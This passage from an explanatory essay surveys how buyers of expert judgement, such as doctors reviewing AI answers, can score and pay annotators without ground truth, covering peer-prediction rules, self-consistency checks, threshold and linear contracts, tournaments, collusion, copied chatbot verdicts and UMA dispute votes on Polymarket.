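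Experts who see a whole batch before reporting may not treat every answer alike. A doctor who has rejected six in a row may approve the seventh to avoid looking harsh. Frongillo (*Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, 2026) proves that under Kong's rule, honesty is still a best response for an expert who sees the whole batch, as long as her colleagues use the same strategy for every answer. The guarantee fails if her colleagues follow a pattern. Two doctors who report approve, reject, approve, reject without reading earn a full point every time, which is 64 times the expected score of honest doctors in the running example. Kong's rule prevents doctors from matching reports through a pattern based on position by giving each doctor the answers in a separate random order.

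Experts' opinions are also more fine-grained than the answer options. Under simple matching, this makes the standard for approval drift towards a point where all experts give the same answer. Frongillo and colleagues find that the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule prevents this but still pulls the standard towards a point the buyer did not choose. Suppose the buyer again sets the mark at 0.1, slightly above the average score of zero. An expert whose score is 0.09 should reject, but she expects a colleague to approve with 48.2% probability, while colleagues approve only 47.2% of all items, so approving pays slightly better. The effective mark falls to zero, where experts approve half of the items. Announcing a strict standard would therefore not get doctors to approve only the safest fifth of answers, even if that was what the developer wanted.

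Kong's rule and the three-person truth serum have the same problem. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking experts for a grade of low, medium or high under Correlated Agreement and letting the buyer convert the grades into approvals and rejections. In their model, this gives the buyer a wider choice of stable standards. The change is easy to make and also preserves more of what the expert thinks.

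### When a shallow cue pays better than expertise

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give an example of peer graders who can judge an essay by its length, its writing or its quality. Half of the essays are long, half are well written and half are good. Graders always agree about length. They recognise good or bad writing 90% of the time, but good or bad quality only 70% of the time. From these figures, the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule would pay as follows:

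| What all graders judge | Matches on the same essay | Matches on different essays | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Writing | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Quality | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |

The least useful judgement earns the most, and subtracting agreement on unrelated essays does not fix this, because the length of one essay does not predict the length of another. A grader who reads for quality while the others check the writing would get 0.096 points instead of 0.32.

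If the buyer knows the cue, the remedy is the same as for mixed topics. The buyer can compare long essays with other long essays, so that agreement about length cancels out. But the buyer may not know which features of a medical answer a hurried doctor notices.

Kong and Schoenebeck propose getting this information from the experts. They assume that more expert people know what less expert people would say. For instance, someone who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa also knows that most people will answer Florida. A grader would therefore give her own evaluation and could add the evaluations that a shallower reading would produce, such as one that considers only grammar. The buyer pays more for deeper information. If there are enough questions, an algorithm can work out from the reports which kinds of judgement are deeper. Otherwise, the buyer has to know this in advance.

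A pharmacologist judging an answer that involves a drug interaction could report both that the answer is unsound and that most doctors will approve it. Asking for both is better than asking for her verdict alone, because she can disagree with most doctors without pretending that she expects them to agree with her. But comparing reports cannot confirm a discovery that only one person made, so the buyer would still need a second expert capable of finding the interaction. The assumption also does not fit disputes like the psychiatrists', where experts disagree because they hold rival standards, not because one side has read less deeply.

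### Written reviews

A reviewer can identify the faulty dose in a written critique but not in a bare rejection. However, a buyer cannot score written critiques by counting matches between them. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu et al., 2024) uses a language model to compare them. Given one reviewer's text, the model estimates how probable a second reviewer's text is. The first reviewer earns more when her text makes the second easier to predict. If both reviewers point out that a dose is unsafe for patients with kidney disease, the first review makes that part of the second more predictable.

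Two reviews of the same answer will resemble each other just because they discuss the same topic. A second version of the rule therefore shows the model a synopsis of the item first, and a reviewer earns only for what the synopsis does not already reveal. This does for text what comparing long essays only with other long essays does, and a buyer could extend it by adding other shallow cues to the synopsis.

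Honest effort is an approximate equilibrium if the language model predicts well enough. In a test on reviews from a machine-learning conference, human-written reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Both models are now old. Nobody had paid the human reviewers by this rule, so the test measured only the rule's ability to rank reviews, not its effect on effort. Two reviewers could defeat the rule by submitting text from the same chatbot, which a later section discusses. Later work also applies such scores to AI models.

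### Do the scores pick out the best experts?

A buyer could use these formulas to decide whom to rehire, even without using them to set pay. Liu, Wang and Chen tested this on 14 sets of forecasts and quiz answers for which the truth was known. They scored each person using only other people's reports, then compared the score with the person's real accuracy.

Surrogate scores had a correlation above 0.8 with accuracy in 9 of the 14 sets, under both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule. Proxy scores reached that level in at most six sets, Kong's determinant rule in at most two, and Correlated Agreement in none. The top scorers under surrogate scoring also included more of the most accurate forecasters, and fewer below-average ones, than the top scorers under the other methods. The comparison favours surrogate scoring because Correlated Agreement and the determinant rule take categories rather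 than probabilities, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is not entirely fair. When they measured accuracy only by how well people ranked the questions, the methods performed about equally.

This is the best evidence for using peer scores, but the conditions were favorable. In the four largest sets, questions averaged between 369 and 1,301 answers, and the majority was right at least 90% of the time. The smallest panels had about 20 people. A developer with three cardiologists per answer would have much noisier estimates. The scores also did not affect the forecasters, so they had no reason to game them.

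### What happened when people were paid this way

Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, ran one of the few experiments with real payments. For a week in October 2018, 891 workers on Mechanical Turk forecast 18 events, such as whether Bitcoin would rise above $6,500, and could update their forecasts daily. One group was paid for accuracy after the events, and another earned daily bonuses under Correlated Agreement. Workers in a third group were paid for accuracy and saw each day which quartile of the group their peer score fell in. A fourth group received both kinds of payment. Average pay was the same in all four groups.

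Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The combined forecast gives more weight to people who updated often and is then moved further from 50%.

| Incentive | Workers | Average individual score | Score of combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 207 | 0.725 | 0.872 |
| Daily peer bonus | 220 | 0.720 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy, with daily peer rank | 238 | 0.726 | 0.891 |
| Accuracy and daily peer bonus | 226 | 0.717 | 0.851 |

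Daily peer bonuses brought people back more often and made them revise their forecasts more, but did not significantly improve average accuracy. On easy questions and those with a steady flow of news, the two groups with peer bonuses did significantly worse under some ways of combining forecasts. Mandal and colleagues suspect that daily payments encouraged needless changes to forecasts on easy questions. They recommend showing people their peer rank without paying for it, and expect this to help more over longer periods, which they did not test.

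Peer bonuses did nearly as well as payment for the truth, but both incentives may have achieved little. No group received a flat fee, so there is no baseline to compare them with. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.75, more than the average worker in any group. The workers also never saw the payment formula. They had only a screen where they could try out forecasts and see how the bonus changed.

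Evidence from classrooms is more encouraging. Mandal and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca in which peer prediction performed well when students graded each other's work. The study used a peer truth serum, which rewards matching on a rare answer more than matching on a common one. Peer grading suits these methods unusually well because many students grade similar assignments and their work overlaps. An instructor can also regrade any assignment that looks wrong, whereas a developer often has nobody to settle a contested medical verdict.

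## Contracts that reward effort

An expert may skim an answer and honestly report her first impression. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, give the example of people who label a tweet after reading only its first sentence. They also cite a study in which 46% of Mechanical Turk workers failed at least one validity check, twice the share among students. To pay for effort, a buyer has to measure it and decide how pay should depend on the measurement.

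### Careful on some items, guessing on the rest

*How Humans Help LLMs* models a skimming annotator as Liu and colleagues did for gold questions. She reads a pair of answers carefully with probability η and otherwise picks one at random. Careful readers can disagree, so when she reads carefully, she prefers the first answer with probability p, the share of careful readers who prefer it.

The usual way to check her is to have a supervisor judge some of the same pairs. If the supervisor prefers the first answer with probability s, the two agree with probability

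½ + 2η(p − ½)(s − ½).

On clear-cut pairs, where p and s are both 0.95, a fully careful annotator agrees with the supervisor 90.5% of the time, and one who reads only 80% of the pairs agrees 82.4% of the time. The supervisor has to inspect about 190 pairs to tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error either way. On close calls, where p and s are both 0.7, the rates are 58% and 56.4%, and the supervisor would have to inspect about 10,000 pairs.

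*How Humans Help LLMs* applies the model to four real preference datasets, using reward models to estimate how people would split on each pair. On three of them (PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra), reaching a reasonable error rate takes roughly 100 to 500 inspected pairs per annotator. Skywork needs far fewer because most of its choices are clear. These figures come from calculations, not a trial with supervisors, and they are optimistic because they assume the true value of p is known for every pair. Even so, a company assessing an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week would have to inspect a few hundred of them every week.

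### Who checks the checker?

A company that can afford that much expert inspection could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but it would then have to find out whether they were careful.

Reviewers also affect what the original expert should earn. *Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed* (2026) compares a bonus paid when the verdict is correct after review with one paid when review leaves the verdict unchanged. Let S be the chance that a correct first verdict is still correct after review, and R the chance that review corrects a wrong one. The bonus needed to motivate the expert is proportional to 1/(S − R) if the buyer pays for correctness and to 1/(S + R − 1) if the buyer pays for agreement. With S at 0.95 and R at 0.2, the agreement bonus has to be five times the correctness bonus, because lazy reviewers approve careless work too. With R at 0.8, the ratio is reversed. A buyer without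 ground truth can pay only for agreement, so this theory favours review only where reviewers catch most mistakes.

*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) calculates pay for a whole chain of monitors. Nobody stands above the last one, so her pay depends on matching the person before her. If careful work costs her c, and r is the correlation between two careful reports, the cheapest contract in the symmetric case pays her an average of

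c(1 + r)/r.

In the running example, r is about 0.25, so the buyer pays about $100 for $20 worth of reading. The incentive also works only if the person before her is careful, so the chain ends in a form of peer prediction and depends on what colleagues do in the same way.

### Asking the same question twice

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking annotators against themselves. The buyer repeats some items within a batch and counts how often the annotator gives the same answer both times. If she guessed, her answers agree half the time. If she read carefully, they agree with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. Overall,

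chance of agreement = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and a doctor gives the same verdict on 86 of 100 repeated items. Solving for η gives 0.8, so she probably read about 80% of the items carefully. Distinguishing her from a fully careful doctor takes about 110 repeated items.

In this model, that number is the same for close calls and clear ones, because the buyer compares the doctor only with herself. She can hold an unusual view and still score high. Repeats also take up her time instead of a supervisor's. In the paper's calculations, the advantage of self-consistency over expert checks was largest on PKU, where people split almost evenly on most pairs.

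The advantage depends on careful people being consistent even on close calls, which is doubtful. Ghafouri and colleagues argued that people often answer rating questions without having an opinion, and such people could change their answers even if they read carefully. If δ is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the buyer needs about 530 repeats.

The formula also assumes that a careless annotator's two answers agree only half the time. They will agree more often if she remembers her first answer. Spacing the repeats weeks apart would help, but a doctor may well still remember an unusual case.

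A worse problem is that someone can be perfectly consistent by following a fixed rule, such as always choosing the longer output. In the example, a fully careful doctor agrees with herself 95% of the time, while a doctor who follows the rule agrees with herself 100% of the time. If the buyer pays for consistency, the doctor who follows the rule earns more and reads almost nothing. Swapping the order of the two outputs exposes someone who always picks the one on the left, but not someone who always picks the longer one. Gold questions in which the longer output is clearly worse would expose the length rule.

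A careful expert can also be consistently wrong. A doctor who learned an outdated dose limit will reject the same correct answers both times she reviews them. The buyer can treat her consistency score as a sign of effort, but not of accuracy.

### Threshold bonuses and linear pay

Once the buyer has a score, the simplest contract pays a fixed bonus if the score reaches a threshold. A linear contract pays a set amount for each check the expert passes. The table compares the two for a doctor with 100 repeated items and δ at 0.1. The threshold contract pays $1,000 if at least 85 pairs of verdicts are consistent, and the linear contract pays $20 for each consistent pair.

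| Share of items read carefully | Chance of clearing the threshold | Expected threshold bonus | Expected linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | over 99.9% | $1,000 | $1,900 |
| 90% | 97% | $973 | $1,810 |
| 80% | 68% | $677 | $1,720 |

Under the threshold contract, the doctor loses only $27 by reading 90% of the items instead of all of them. Reading only 80% costs her almost $300 more. She therefore has a strong reason not to fall far below 90%, but little reason to go above it. Under the linear contract, each ten-point cut costs her $90. The buyer could raise the threshold to 93, but then even a fully careful doctor would miss the bonus 13% of the time through bad luck. If she dislikes risk, the buyer has to pay her extra to accept that chance.

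*How Humans Help LLMs* measures each contract against an ideal in which the buyer can see exactly how careful the annotator is. Let n be the number of checks and I the Fisher information, a measure of how much one check reveals about her care. For self-consistency,

I = (1 − δ)² / [1 − (1 − δ)²η²].

The buyer's loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to

- 1/√(I n log n) under the best threshold contract
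- 1/(I n) under the best linear contract.

No contract can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 removes 90% of the loss under linear pay and about 74% under a threshold contract. These rates leave out constants, so they do not show which contract is better with 50 checks.

Linear pay works well because luck averages out over many checks, while extra care still earns the annotator more. If pay instead depends on passing a threshold, she responds to more checks by cutting her effort until she only just passes, as she does with gold questions. All of this matters only because she dislikes risk. If she did not, and the buyer could set pay freely, one check would work as well as a thousand, provided enough money depended on it.

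The comparison reverses if effort has only a few possible levels. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) proves that in that case the loss under a threshold contract shrinks exponentially, the fastest possible rate.

| | Any level of effort is possible | Effort has a few fixed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold contract | 1/√(n log n) | exponential |
| Linear contract | 1/n | slower than exponential |
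| Best possible contract | 1/n | exponential |

Suppose a doctor can either read everything or guess everything. With 20 repeated items and a threshold of 15, the careful doctor passes more than 99.9% of the time and the guesser about 2% of the time. The buyer can easily tell them apart because neither has the option of reading slightly less. The closer together the possible levels of effort are, the more checks the buyer needs, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

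Frick and colleagues also find that the threshold should be lenient. With plenty of data, the main waste comes from careful people failing rather than careless people passing. This seems to fit practice. In a survey they cite, firms' most common policy was to give the bonus to 75–100% of workers.

Other theoretical work suggests that the choice of contract matters less than the rates imply. *Midterm Review* (2026) proves that if pay is capped and the worker can only work or shirk, the employer loses nothing by using a threshold contract. *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (2025) gives an example in which an investor who hires an adviser ends up about 9% better off with a threshold contract than with a linear one. In its model, the best contract is never worth more than twice the best linear one. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide for researchers who study how people make decisions with AI, mentions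 both kinds of bonus and recommends pilot studies.

Doctors can read more or less closely, so a buyer who wants full attention has some reason to prefer linear pay. A buyer who mainly wants to remove people who read nothing needs only a lenient threshold. Both recommendations come from proofs and simulations, and both assume that a higher score requires more care. That assumption fails under either contract if doctors always choose the longer output.

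### Prizes for the best reviewer

Linear pay can be expensive. In the table, a careful doctor earns $1,900, but she would have earned $1,000 by guessing, and the buyer may not be able to cut her base fee by $1,000.

Zhang and Schoenebeck give a starker example. Full effort costs a worker $10 and scores 10 points on average, while 90% effort costs $9 and scores 9.9. The last dollar of effort adds only 0.1 points, so the buyer has to pay $10 a point, or $100 on average, to make full effort worthwhile. If pay could be negative, the buyer could subtract 9 points from every score and pay only $10 on average.

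Zhang and Schoenebeck propose a tournament instead, in which pay depends on a worker's rank. In their simulations, which used models of workers fitted to real data, tournaments elicited effort for much less money than linear pay. But if only the top scorer wins, a worker may gain from a false report that lowers her score on average but makes it more variable. Adding random noise to the scores makes such reports less useful, but it also weakens the incentive to work.

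There is some evidence from specialists. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, built a test for AI models with questions from 261 fields. Graduate students and senior industry experts reviewed the questions, at first for flat pay. Later, two reviewers judged each question independently, and the one with the higher score won a bonus if that score cleared a minimum. Jin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every reviewer prefers high effort if

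bonus > extra cost of high effort / smallest increase in the chance of winning.

If careful reviewing costs $20 more and raises the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points, the bonus has to exceed $80.

| | Flat pay | Tournament and audits |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught in review | 41% | 58% |
| Flaws that only one reviewer caught | 49% | 32% |
| Approved questions that failed an audit | 8.7% | 3.4% |

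The improvement is encouraging, but the tournament may not have caused all of it. Jin and colleagues did not assign reviewers at random, and they introduced audits, with a joint penalty for missed flaws, at the same time as the bonus. They say the flat-pay phase had no audits, so it is unclear where its 8.7% comes from. The scoring method is also unclear, but it appears to add up the marks that a reviewer gave the question, which would favour the more generous reviewer.

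Tournaments can also discourage people who expect to lose. Macmillan, a textbook publisher, reports that other golfers took 0.8 more strokes on average when Tiger Woods entered a tournament, and many tournaments are won by a single stroke. A buyer who has a leading cardiologist compete against a recent graduate may get less effort from both. It therefore makes sense to match reviewers of similar ability or give the weaker one a head start.

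### Pay by the hour or by the case

The best evidence that the form of pay changes skilled people's effort comes from law. In 2017 North Carolina made six counties pay court-appointed defence lawyers a flat fee per case instead of an hourly rate. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) compared these counties with others that kept hourly pay. A newer version, *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense*, found that the change made defendants 11% more likely to be convicted and 37% more likely to be incarcerated. Most of the increase came from guilty pleas, and Lee attributes it mainly to lawyers making less effort.

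These were real cases with serious consequences for the lawyers' clients. A plea ends a case quickly, as an approval can end a review. A doctor paid a flat fee per medical answer has the same reason to finish early, and nobody is likely to trace a bad result back to her.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Jin and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions whose reviewers had about five minutes to verify each item. A later audit found that about 29% of its biology and chemistry items conflicted with published research. Jin and colleagues attribute these conflicts to reviewers' flat pay and to prizes for stumping AI models, but the audit did not test that explanation.

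Paying for time does not guarantee quality either. In 1999 Quebec began offering specialist physicians a fixed daily payment plus a reduced fee for each service, in place of full fees. *Healthcare Quality by Specialists under a Mixed Compensation System* followed 320,441 patients from 1996 to 2016 and concluded that the change lowered the quality of care. Physicians could choose whether to join the scheme (Dumont, Fortin and colleagues, 2008, *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*), so the researchers had to adjust for differences between those who joined and those who did not. Doctors paid for their time do not lose income by being thorough, but they are not rewarded for using that time well.

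### When a bonus replaces a sense of duty

A bonus can also weaken the motives that already make an expert careful, an effect economists call crowding out. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. One explanation is that the parents had felt an obligation to be on time and now saw lateness as a service they could buy. A doctor who learns that 85 consistent verdicts out of 100 earn the full bonus may likewise decide that the buyer does not mind inconsistency in the other 15.

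It is hard to know how much this crowding out matters for specialists. North Carolina's lawyers had a professional duty to their clients, yet a flat fee still reduced their effort, so a sense of duty is not enough. The reviewers in the study by Jin and colleagues caught more flaws after the bonus began, so any loss of motivation was probably smaller than the combined gain from the bonus and audits. Neither study measured motivation directly. A developer could learn more by offering the bonus to a random half of its experts and auditing both halves equally. Any serious crowding out should be easiest to see among experts who were already careful under flat pay.

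## Collusion and copied chatbot answers

Most of the payment rules so far assume that each expert decides alone what to report. But experts who get their verdicts from the same place can agree perfectly without reading anything. Doctors may explicitly agree on what to report, for instance in a shared chat group, or one person may run several accounts. People may also converge on an answer without communicating, as the players in the candy game did, or they may all consult the same outside source, now usually a chatbot.

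These cases call for different remedies. Experts who explicitly agree to collude leave messages behind, and any of them can report the others. Someone using several accounts has no partner to report her, but an identity check can expose her. Experts who converge on an answer without communicating, or who use the same chatbot, have made no agreement to uncover.

### What copied verdicts earn

Rules that compare verdicts across many questions give no points for blanket approval, but experts can still collude by varying their reports from item to item. Suppose two doctors agree to approve every answer with an even number of words, which half of the answers have. Their verdicts always match when they review the same answer, and match half the time when they review different ones. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, against 0.125 for honest work. Shuffling the answers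 doesn't prevent this, because the doctors base their verdicts on the text of each answer.

Doctors who copy from the same chatbot can get the same effect without any code. If the chatbot approves half of the answers and two doctors who have never met both paste its verdicts, each earns 0.5 points. In the table, the chatbot is as accurate as a careful doctor, approving 75% of sound answers and 25% of unsound ones, and its errors are independent of the doctors' errors.

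| What the doctor does | Matches with a colleague who does the same | Points with that colleague | Points with an honest colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 63% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the word-count code | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pastes the chatbot's verdict | 100% | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Unlike the word-count code, copying the chatbot's verdicts works without an accomplice. A doctor who does this earns as much as a careful reader even if everyone else is honest, and she saves $20 worth of reading. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, she earns 0.225 points, and careful reading is no longer an equilibrium.

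Audits don't stop doctors from copying a chatbot's answers, because an accurate verdict earns the same reward whether or not it was copied. A buyer might not mind accurate copied verdicts, but could have got them directly from the chatbot for a few cents. Copying does the most damage when the chatbot tends to miss the same things as the model the doctor is supposed to be checking.

### Making agreements expensive

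A buyer can weaken a ring by matching doctors at random, so that its members are usually paired with honest doctors. In a pool of 100 doctors with a ring of five, a member is paired with another member 4% of the time. That member can expect 0.02 points from using the word-count code and 0.12 from reading honestly. The code pays better once the ring has about 21 members, or about 11 if the buyer pays twice the minimum per point and the members count the time they save. Random matching therefore needs a large pool of people qualified to judge the same answers. If there are only three cardiologists and two collude, each colluder is paired with the other half of the time and can expect 0.25 points from the code.

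*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) tested several payment rules against groups that coordinated on constant or random reports. A version of Correlated Agreement for mixed tasks paid more for honest reports than for coordinated ones, however many people joined the group. Two simpler rules sometimes paid more for coordinated random reports. These results are encouraging about crude collusion, but the coordinated reports in the test did not depend on the items, whereas reports based on an item's word count or a chatbot's verdict do.

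Larger panels help only while colluders are a minority of the pool. If a ring makes up a fifth of a large pool, it has a majority on about 10% of randomly drawn three-doctor panels but only 2% of nine-doctor panels, though the buyer pays for three times as many verdicts. If the ring makes up 60% of the pool, moving from three doctors to nine raises its chance of a majority from 65% to 73%.

The buyer can also add a few trusted doctors whose honesty is not in doubt. Suppose everyone else uses the word-count code. If a share t of a doctor's comparisons are with trusted colleagues, honest reading pays better only if

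0.125 × t > 0.5 × (1 − t),

so at least 80% of comparisons would have to involve a trusted doctor. It is much cheaper to ignore the other comparisons and pay only for agreement with trusted doctors beyond chance. If they judge a tenth of the answers, each point has to be worth $1,600, and nobody else may know which answers they judged. This is really an audit by another name, with the same cost in trusted reviewers' time.

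Jurca and Faltings point out that no payment formula can prevent collusion if all the experts collude and can pay each other, because the group can compensate anyone who would gain by leaving it. They therefore look for payments that work when some experts stay out of the coalition, or when colluders cannot share their earnings. They also distinguish colluders who all follow the same strategy from those who take different roles. For example, if the formula penalizes unanimous answers, the group can appoint one member to dissent, but this takes more coordination.

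*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) also studies coalitions of limited size. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey, concludes that preventing every form of collusion is probably impossible. Dividing people into separate groups helps somewhat, but members of different groups can still collude. According to the survey, a rule should at least not encourage collusion. Its example of a rule that does is one that gives a person aid if a neighbour confirms that he is poor. Paying two doctors whenever their verdicts match also encourages them to collude.

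### How many annotators use chatbots?

The retail expert who used chatbots to meet a shrinking time target is only one case. Few studies measure how common this is, and most of them cover ordinary online workers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to summarise texts.

The newest survey, reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), asked researchers rather than workers. It found that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds had noticed machine-written ones, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. The figures don't measure what share of workers used a chatbot, and some researchers may have missed machine-written answers or never looked for them.

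Most of the 44 relied on clues in the writing. About 64% had noticed an AI-like style and 43% had noticed overly fluent or generic responses, while only 20% had heard workers volunteer that they used AI. An approval or a score out of five contains no such clues, so copied verdicts are much harder to spot than copied essays.

Nobody appears to have measured how often doctors, lawyers or other specialists who judge AI outputs copy chatbot answers. The nearest evidence is about what experts write. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of scientific papers in which the use of language models rose most in computer science, by as much as 17%. That figure can't be assumed to hold for paid judgements, where the motives and checks are different.

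### Paying for what the chatbot did not know

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose scoring only the agreement that a chatbot's answers cannot explain. For doctors' verdicts, their method works as follows:

1. The buyer asks a chatbot to judge the same answers.
2. The buyer puts the answers it approved in one group and those it rejected in another.
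3. The buyer scores each doctor by the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, but compares different answers only within the same group.
4. The buyer averages the scores, weighting each group by its size.

This is the same remedy as for shallow cues, except that the chatbot's verdict replaces an essay's length. If both doctors paste exactly the verdicts the buyer obtained, their verdicts within a group always match, whether they are compared on the same answer or on different ones, so their score falls from 0.5 to zero. With the 75%-accurate chatbot, careful doctors still expect 0.094 points each.

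The correction does not reduce the payoff from the word-count code, which still earns 0.5. It also makes honest work more expensive to reward as chatbots improve, because doctors have less to add. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, careful doctors expect only 0.024 points, so a point must be worth about $840 to cover $20 of reading, compared with $160 under the original rule.

Real chatbots vary from run to run, so the buyer may get a different verdict from the ones the doctors copy. The strongest version of Zhang and colleagues' proof therefore needs two assumptions. First, a doctor's copied verdict must reveal almost nothing about the truth beyond what the buyer's own chatbot verdict reveals. Second, among cases where the truth and the buyer's chatbot verdict are the same, two doctors' copied verdicts must be almost unrelated to each other.

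Zhang and colleagues tested the assumptions on two collections of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The other contained 10,461 comparisons between pairs of AI answers, each judged by two ordinary labellers and two experts recruited through Prolific. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then labelled the same items.

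Neither strong assumption held. Outputs from separate runs of the same model remained related even after the correction, and often much more so when the correction used a different model from the one the cheaters used. When the buyer does not know which model people are using, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score with each likely model and keeping the lowest.

A weaker assumption is enough if cheaters copy or guess on some items and report honestly on the rest. After the correction, two honest people must agree more than two copiers do, and more than a copier and an honest person do. When the buyer used the same model as the cheaters, this held in every case except GPT-4 on the comparisons between AI answers, where the measure of remaining agreement was 0.256 for two copiers and 0.225 for two honest people. That task is the closest to collecting preference data, and a panel that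 all used GPT-4 could have outscored an honest one on it.

The method still worked well when most people were honest. Zhang and colleagues replaced up to a fifth of the labellers with simulated chatbot users and added others who guessed or usually gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that an original labeller outscored a simulated cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Simple agreement | Correlated Agreement | Dawid and Skene's method | Corrected for the chatbot |
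|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Comparing AI answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The correction helped a little on the comments and a lot on the AI answers, where it also prevented the worst failures. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, Correlated Agreement scored 0.43 or less on the AI answers, so it ranked cheaters above honest people more often than not. The same cutoff for the corrected method was 0.77. Running the chatbot on half of the items was usually enough to beat ordinary Correlated Agreement, so the extra cost is low.

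The test simulated all the cheaters and treated the original labels as honest, although some of the workers who provided them may have cheated too. It measured how well the scores detect copying, not whether paying workers based on the scores would discourage it. Older methods can do better when only a few people copy or when each uses a different model, because the copied answers then stand out.

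For specialists, the bigger problem is the assumption that people copy without thinking. Zhang and colleagues prove that people can sometimes earn more by doing the work and then combining their own conclusion with the chatbot's, for instance by answering "yes" if either conclusion is "yes". They regard this as impractical for crowd workers. But a physician might naturally read an answer, ask a chatbot for a second opinion and reject the answer if either she or the chatbot finds a danger. This may even improve her verdict, and the method cannot reliably distinguish it from cheating.

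The test also used models that are now old. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human annotators about as much as the annotators agreed with each other, while 165 crowd workers agreed with the annotators less. The correction could still work on such models. It separated GPT-4 from people even though GPT-4's labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other in the comparison data. However, Zhang and colleagues concede that if models become much better than people, the agreement that remains may reflect people's shared mistakes, in which case the buyer would be paying doctors for errors that the chatbot avoids.

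The correction can also be applied to written critiques, which two reviewers could otherwise fake with the same chatbot. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each review of a scientific paper into 19 scores for qualities such as novelty and writing quality. They removed whatever resembled a chatbot's own review and compared what was left. Their proofs do not cover this version, so it is best used to choose which reviews to audit.

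### Token holders who settle bets

Votes that settle online bets show what happens when agreement decides where large sums go. Polymarket, a prediction market, settles bets through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects, the outcome stands. If someone objects and the dispute goes to a vote, holders of UMA's digital token decide, and those who vote against the final result lose part of their stake. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%.

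Other systems use similar votes. Augur lets token holders stake money on rival outcomes. Kleros, an online court, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, rewards those who vote with the majority, and allows appeals to larger panels. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither UMA nor Augur has an independent check on the vote. Voters are in effect staking money on matching each other's votes.

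The best-known failure came in March 2025, in a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The market had about $7 million in trades. There was no agreement, but voters settled it as "yes". One token holder allegedly used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

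A quarter of the votes is well short of the 65% needed to win, so others must have voted the same way. *SoK* (2025), a review of these markets, suggests that voters normally coordinate on the truth because it is the obvious answer, but may be afraid to vote for it if a large holder visibly backs something else. One person with several accounts can then lead the others to vote the same way without any explicit agreement. The review recommends secret ballots, randomly chosen voters and larger panels on appeal. UMA already keeps votes sealed until everyone has voted, but large holders can still announce their views.

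Voters often have money on the outcome too. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct stake in the result. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted voting on his own bets and argued that people without a stake would be too ignorant to judge. A buyer of specialist judgement faces a milder form of this choice between informed and disinterested judges, because the few people who understand a rare disease often know each other.

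An explicit agreement to collude is hard to prove even when every transaction is public. DL News found that prominent members of one traders' chat group had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost. But it could not verify claims that they had coordinated, and one of the biggest winners denied wrongdoing.

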